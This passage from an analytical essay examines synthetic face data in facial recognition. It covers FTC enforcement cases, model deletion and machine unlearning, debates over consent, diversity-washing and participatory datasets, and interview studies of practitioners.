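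Verifying deletion remains difficult, and synthetic faces are easy to sell. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in statements sworn under penalty of perjury, and the FTC could demand records and interview employees. These are serious powers, but they work best when a company has kept honest records. If a firm bought a dataset of synthetic faces from Everalbum, it might not know what data the generator had been trained on, and an order against Everalbum would not ordinarily require that firm to delete anything.

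### If Rite Aid had used synthetic faces

Whitney and Norman's main hypothetical concerns Rite Aid, which used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that banned the company for five years from using the technology for surveillance, over allegations that it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers in hundreds of stores. Whitney and Norman say that Rite Aid trained its system on footage from its stores without consent. They argue that a deception case could therefore have stopped the system during training, before it misidentified anyone. If Rite Aid had trained it on synthetic faces, the FTC would have had to rely on unfairness alone. An unfairness claim was enough against Rite Aid, which had skipped basic risk assessments and violated an earlier settlement, but it might not be enough against a more careful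 company.

This misdescribes the system. In its 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had obtained the technology from two vendors. The images from store cameras and employees' phones went into a watchlist of people for the software to look for. Many of the images were poor, which contributed to thousands of false alerts. The FTC did not allege that store footage had trained the software.

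The difference matters because a store's watchlist must contain real pictures of the people it wants to find, however the vendor trained the software. Those people can object to how the store got the pictures and what it did with them, so synthetic training data would have changed very little in the Rite Aid case. The settlement also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, so the FTC can obtain model deletion through unfairness claims too.

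Whitney and Norman are right that the unfairness case came late. Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020, and the FTC acted three years after the company stopped. But deception cases have also been slow. Everalbum started training on its users' faces more than three years before the FTC announced a settlement, and by then it was selling the resulting technology.

### False claims about the dataset

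Deception law covers what a company tells its customers as well as what it tells the people in its data. A developer who trains on synthetic faces will still want to advertise, and must still do so truthfully. The FTC's case against IntelliVision, whose facial recognition software went into home security products, shows how the law can apply to claims made to customers.

IntelliVision said it had trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and made variants of them with software, counting each altered copy as a new person. IntelliVision also advertised "zero gender or racial bias", although its error rates differed substantially by race and sex. The FTC announced a settlement in December 2024 and issued the final order on 8 January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

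The order bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias unless competent testing supports them. According to the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company must also document each test, including the source and number of the images, how many different people they show, and any techniques used to modify them, which is a lineage requirement for test data. If a vendor had kept such a record for Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a buyer could have seen that 100,000 images came from 511 scans.

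Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chair, declined to define bias as unequal error rates in his separate statement on the bias charge. But he argued that a company that uses an ambiguous word must be able to support every reasonable meaning a consumer might give it, and that equal error rates were one such meaning. The same reasoning could apply to a developer who calls a synthetic dataset "diverse" when only the group counts are equal, or who advertises artificial faces as free of personal data after training the generator on real people's faces.

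The IntelliVision case is a good but incomplete answer to the claim that synthetic data defeats deception law. The FTC needs a statement or a misleading omission to challenge, so a vendor that says little about its data is safer than one that boasts about it. The remedy was also milder than Everalbum's, since IntelliVision had to stop making unsupported claims but did not have to delete its software.

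### Model deletion since 2024

A more recent case suggests that model deletion depends on the FTC's choices at least as much as on the kind of data involved. In September 2014 the founder of Clarifai, an AI company, asked the dating site OkCupid for user photographs to train on. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, and the site gave it nearly three million photographs, along with users' demographic and location data. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, this broke OkCupid's privacy policy, and the site and its parent company then spent years concealing it. The case seems very well suited to the deception route, because the photographs were real, the promise was explicit and the recipient was known.

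The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in March, prohibits OkCupid and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy practices. It does not require anyone to delete data or models, and Clarifai is not a party to it. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) calls the case the agency's first privacy action under Section 5 since Ferguson became chair, and notes that the settlement lacks the compliance programme that many earlier settlements imposed.

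Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs. Nine days later, the company told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It did not tell Reuters how many models there were or how long it had used them. Clarifai's customers could have relied on those models for more than eleven years, and the public has only the company's word about what it deleted.

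Whitney has since written about a less drastic remedy, machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove or reduce the influence of particular data. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, groups the methods into three families. Structural methods are designed to remove the data's influence exactly, but often need a great deal of computing power. Approximate retraining needs less computing power but is less precise. Output suppression leaves the information in the model and stops users from seeing it.

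Hutson and colleagues propose that regulators match the remedy to the severity of the violation, from targeted unlearning to deletion of the whole model. This would give the FTC an option between deleting everything, as with Everalbum, and deleting nothing, as in the OkCupid order. But they regard unlearning as only a partial remedy, because traces of the data can survive in a model and attackers can sometimes infer or reconstruct the data meant to be removed. They also warn that an incomplete technical fix could replace real accountability.

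Synthetic data would make unlearning harder still. Suppose a company trained a generator on a man's photographs without permission, then trained a recognition model on the generator's output. The recognition model's training set would contain none of his photographs to remove. To find out how the model would behave without their influence, the company would have to retrain the generator without them, make a new set of artificial faces and retrain the recognition model on those. That could cost as much as deleting both models and starting over, and it would be possible only if the company still knew which photographs it had used to train the first generator.

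## Who controls made-up data, and how researchers received the paper

Consent and deletion protect people whose pictures a company has used. Whitney and Norman's broader argument is about power, and it covers everyone the finished system may be used on. When a company makes faces instead of collecting photographs, its designers decide what people in each group look like, and those people have little say. Whitney and Norman present diversity-washing and consent circumvention as examples of this shift in power. Diversity-washing replaces evidence about a group with the designers' idea of it, and consent circumvention removes a way for people to object to how a company uses their faces.

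### Deciding for people who share a trait

The argument draws on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she argues that powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn about populations, not particular individuals. In the LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, she gives the example of agreeing to let Google collect her data, perhaps even for a wage. Google could then use facts that place her in groups, such as that she admits to loving cats or lets her phone battery die, to profile other people in the same groups. Viljoen calls the relation between a person and the company that collects her data vertical, and the relation among people who share a trait horizontal.

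The same applies to facial recognition. A Black shopper's risk of a false match depends partly on the Black faces in the training data, although her own face is not among them. If those faces are synthetic, their designers chose the features from which the software learned to tell people like her apart. Whitney and Norman add that this happens mostly to people whom existing datasets neglect, since a developer who had enough photographs of them, and their consent, would not need to make synthetic ones. The company that makes the faces may also train the system and evaluate its performance.

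On this account, something could still be wrong even when volunteers have properly agreed to have their faces scanned, because they cannot consent on behalf of the shopper.

It also challenges Whitney and Norman's reliance on consent as a safeguard. Viljoen (2021), in *Socializing Data Value*, criticises proposals to give individuals more control over their data for overlooking the relations among people. If she is right, better consent forms would return little power to model subjects, whether the faces were real or synthetic. Whitney and Norman defend consent on practical grounds. They call it a limited form of participation, but one that companies have a legal reason to respect, whereas a company can decline to consult the public.

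How much power synthetic data shifts to dataset makers depends on what it is compared with. The researchers who scraped CASIA-WebFace gave the celebrities in it no say, and people who label real photographs often assign races or genders that the subjects would not choose for themselves. But a photograph contains details that no designer picked, and the person in it can recognise herself and complain, neither of which is true of a synthetic face. The software vendor may also have more power than the dataset's maker. Norman, for example, wanted a racially varied dataset but at first got whatever Synthesis AI's library contained.

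### Synthetic data made by the people it represents

Whitney and Norman's remedy is "participatory synthetic data", which the groups concerned would make to represent themselves. They point to Indigenous Data Sovereignty, a movement for Indigenous peoples' control over data about them, which has successfully resisted categories that outsiders imposed. They offer no detailed design or pilot project, but in one version, an association of women who wear headscarves might recruit volunteers for scans, choose which styles to include, reject faces that look wrong, and license the dataset for accuracy tests but not for police surveillance.

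This would go well beyond ordinary consultation. Whitney and Norman borrow a five-level scale of participation from Patel and colleagues, which runs from telling people how their data is used to letting citizen-led boards make decisions. A company that showed its finished faces to a focus group would reach only the second-lowest level.

Most of the groups in a face dataset have no obvious representative. An Indigenous nation may have a government that can decide for its members, but nobody has that authority for "Asian people" or "Black women". Members of a group may also disagree about whether to help at all, since more accurate recognition could reduce false accusations but also make surveillance more effective. To have real control, a group would therefore need the power to refuse. Even then, by Viljoen's reasoning, the headscarf association's choices would affect women who had never joined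 it.

Participation also needs funding. Paying 500 people $75 each for a scanning session would cost $37,500, before equipment, rendering or meetings. Whitney and Norman acknowledge that participation can become unrecognised labour, and cite research by Groves and colleagues which found that the profit motive and worries about exploitation hold back participatory methods in commercial AI labs. They suggest that companies may become more willing to pay as generated material fills the web and carefully made data becomes more valuable. That is plausible, but a company that pays for accurate data can still keep control of it.

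Community control would not by itself make the data accurate. Members could spot a badly draped scarf, but they could not judge by eye whether recognition software would tell the synthetic faces apart as well as it does real ones. Synthetic data adds no empirical information to its source, as Susser and Seeman (2024) point out in *Critical Provocations for Synthetic Data*, so the community would have to contribute new scans or photographs as well as opinions. Turning those images into synthetic faces could protect the volunteers' privacy and show each face in varied lighting.

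### An award and some brief citations

The paper won one of several Best Paper Awards that ACM FAccT gave in 2024. The work also appeared that year as a poster at a workshop on generative AI and law at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The poster was titled *Real Risks for Fake Data* and listed Whitney as its only author.

Three later articles cite the paper as a warning. Martin and Newell (2024), in *Synthetic Data, Synthetic Media, and Surveillance*, mention it in passing as an example of work on ethical risks. A review of research on synthetic text, *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data* (Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), lists both of the paper's risks among the known problems. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, cite it for the idea that treating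 synthetic data as a cure-all can undermine democratic control of data. The citations are brief, and none disputes or tests the paper's argument. All three articles are academic, so they are not evidence that any regulator or company has acted on it.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues provide evidence that extends the point about diversity from faces to text, although their review was not designed to do so. They analysed 52 papers from five AI and computational linguistics conferences that described ways to generate synthetic text. Twenty-five used the word "diverse" or "diversity", and eight addressed problems that affect non-dominant groups, but most treated diversity superficially. Typically, researchers might offer a tool for speakers of a language without asking what those speakers needed. Only one paper started from particular users, online shoppers in regions with low English proficiency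 who often misspelled their searches.

### What practitioners say about their own synthetic data

Whitney and Norman ended their paper by saying they hoped to study how practitioners use synthetic data. A separate team, Kapania and colleagues, did a study of that kind, interviewing 19 practitioners who were building generative AI systems and 10 experts in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States, between May and August 2024. They asked about data produced with one generative model to train or test another.

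Many practitioners said that synthetic data depicted smaller populations badly. One explained that models learn more from text about marginalised groups than from text by them, so the output "almost feels like a caricature of that group". Another wanted varied prompts about cultural identity for a safety test and found that "all the responses were about tacos". The instructions had accidentally included a single example that mentioned Mexican food, and it overrode the rest. Someone noticed this distortion but could easily have missed a subtler one. One expert was wary of using synthetic data in evaluation at all, because test cases that misrepresent minorities can create false confidence in a system. Whitney and Norman have the same worry about face datasets.

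Checks on the data were mostly informal. Practitioners described "eyeballing" or "spot-checking", which could mean scrolling through a dataset to see whether it made sense. One team measured diversity by counting how many non-redundant examples the model produced, which is a poor measure of whether those examples cover the ways people differ. Another relied on the model's own confidence in its output and admitted that this was circular. A few ran small studies with doctors or other specialists. Several practitioners knew that their checks were inadequate but blamed deadlines, and one said that repeated attempts to document synthetic data better had failed because the team worked so fast.

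The interviews also support the claim about consent, and more directly than Whitney and Norman's own examples do. One practitioner said that synthetic data avoided the "lengthier processes" of securing data rights. Another said that the company had to delete real customers' feedback after 30 days and answer requests about it under European data protection law, while the synthetic version "does not have those same encumbrances". Practitioners admitted that the law here was unclear. One responsible-AI expert argued that the link between a person, their data and a training set is among the most effective routes to participation or redress, and that synthetic data weakens that link.

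All but three of the practitioners worked mainly with text, and only one worked mainly with images. This matters most for the findings on depiction and checking. A caricature in prose is a different fault from a set of faces that are too alike, and face researchers may rely less on checking by eye because they can measure similarity with embeddings. The wish to escape data-protection duties could arise with any personal data. The study also excluded faces made purely with 3D graphics, and 29 interviews cannot establish how common any practice is. Kapania and colleagues did not interview people as data subjects, so their evidence on lost agency is expert judgement. Toft Djanegara, in *This Person Does Not Exist*, describes a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that uses expert interviews to study synthetic faces specifically.

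### Whether good practice is enough

Helm, Lipp and Pujadas (2024) go further than Whitney and Norman. In *Generating reality and silencing debate*, they argue that synthetic data shuts down political arguments by making them look like problems with a technical solution. For example, a company accused of discrimination can produce a balanced dataset without answering questions about who designs its systems or whether anyone should use them. The remaining ethical decisions then fall to the company's own data scientists.

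Their most concrete example is IDEMIA, a security company that describes its synthetic images for criminal investigation software as "completely fictional". Helm and colleagues sketch how a developer might make such images by scripting a stereotypical crime scene from statistics, staging and recording it, then using a GAN to generate more footage from the recording. The images might identify nobody, but software trained on them could still direct suspicion at people who fit the stereotype. They therefore want privacy to protect people as members of groups, which is close to Viljoen's point about horizontal relations. They also object that enthusiasm for synthetic data draws attention away from alternatives, such as systems that learn from experts as they work and need far less training data.

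Toh and Park's *Fake It Till You Make It* (2025), whose title echoes Microsoft's paper on synthetic faces, argues that proponents of synthetic data wrongly blame bias on a lack of diverse data instead of on social and political inequality. A police force could indeed use a perfectly balanced system to watch one neighbourhood far more closely than another. But unequal error rates are a harm too, and better data can sometimes reduce them. Toh and Park also say that synthetic data worsens inequality and creates new forms of it. The evidence on faces doesn't support that as a general rule, since it includes some improvement as well as many failures.

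Fitzgerald's *Why Synthetic Data Can Never Be Ethical* (2024) takes the most absolute position. According to Martin and Newell, Fitzgerald equates being ethical with being accountable, and argues that synthetic data makes automated systems, which already lack accountability, even less accountable. The premise is reasonable, but the headscarf association makes "never" hard to defend, because it would answer to its members and could publish how it made every face. Susser and Seeman are more moderate. They warn that synthetic data can distance decisions from the people affected and lend legitimacy to surveillance, but accept that it can solve real problems.

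Others think rules and good practice can manage the risks. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe guidance from the United Nations University and the Alan Turing Institute, whose recommendations include recording where data came from, limiting its uses and checking models against real data. Kapania and colleagues call for similar records, more systematic checks and meaningful community involvement. They don't treat synthetic data as inherently bad, partly because many safety tests would not happen without it and because it can spare workers from reading or viewing violent material.

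Records and checks would address poor likenesses and untraceable sources, but they would not give the people represented a vote or change who owns the tools. Kapania and colleagues observe that small companies will probably use models rented from the technology giants to generate the synthetic data that is supposed to let them compete without huge collections of real data.

The law poses a similar problem. In *The Synthetic Mirror*, Momha (2025) recommends amending existing rules to recognise synthetic data as a separate category. Susser and Seeman worry about this kind of separation, because people attach privacy and consent requirements to "real" data and assume that synthetic data is free of them. The effect of a new category would depend on its rules. Lawmakers could require developers to disclose whose photographs trained a generator, or they could exempt the generator's output from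 deletion requests. Some practitioners in the interview study already work as though that exemption existed.
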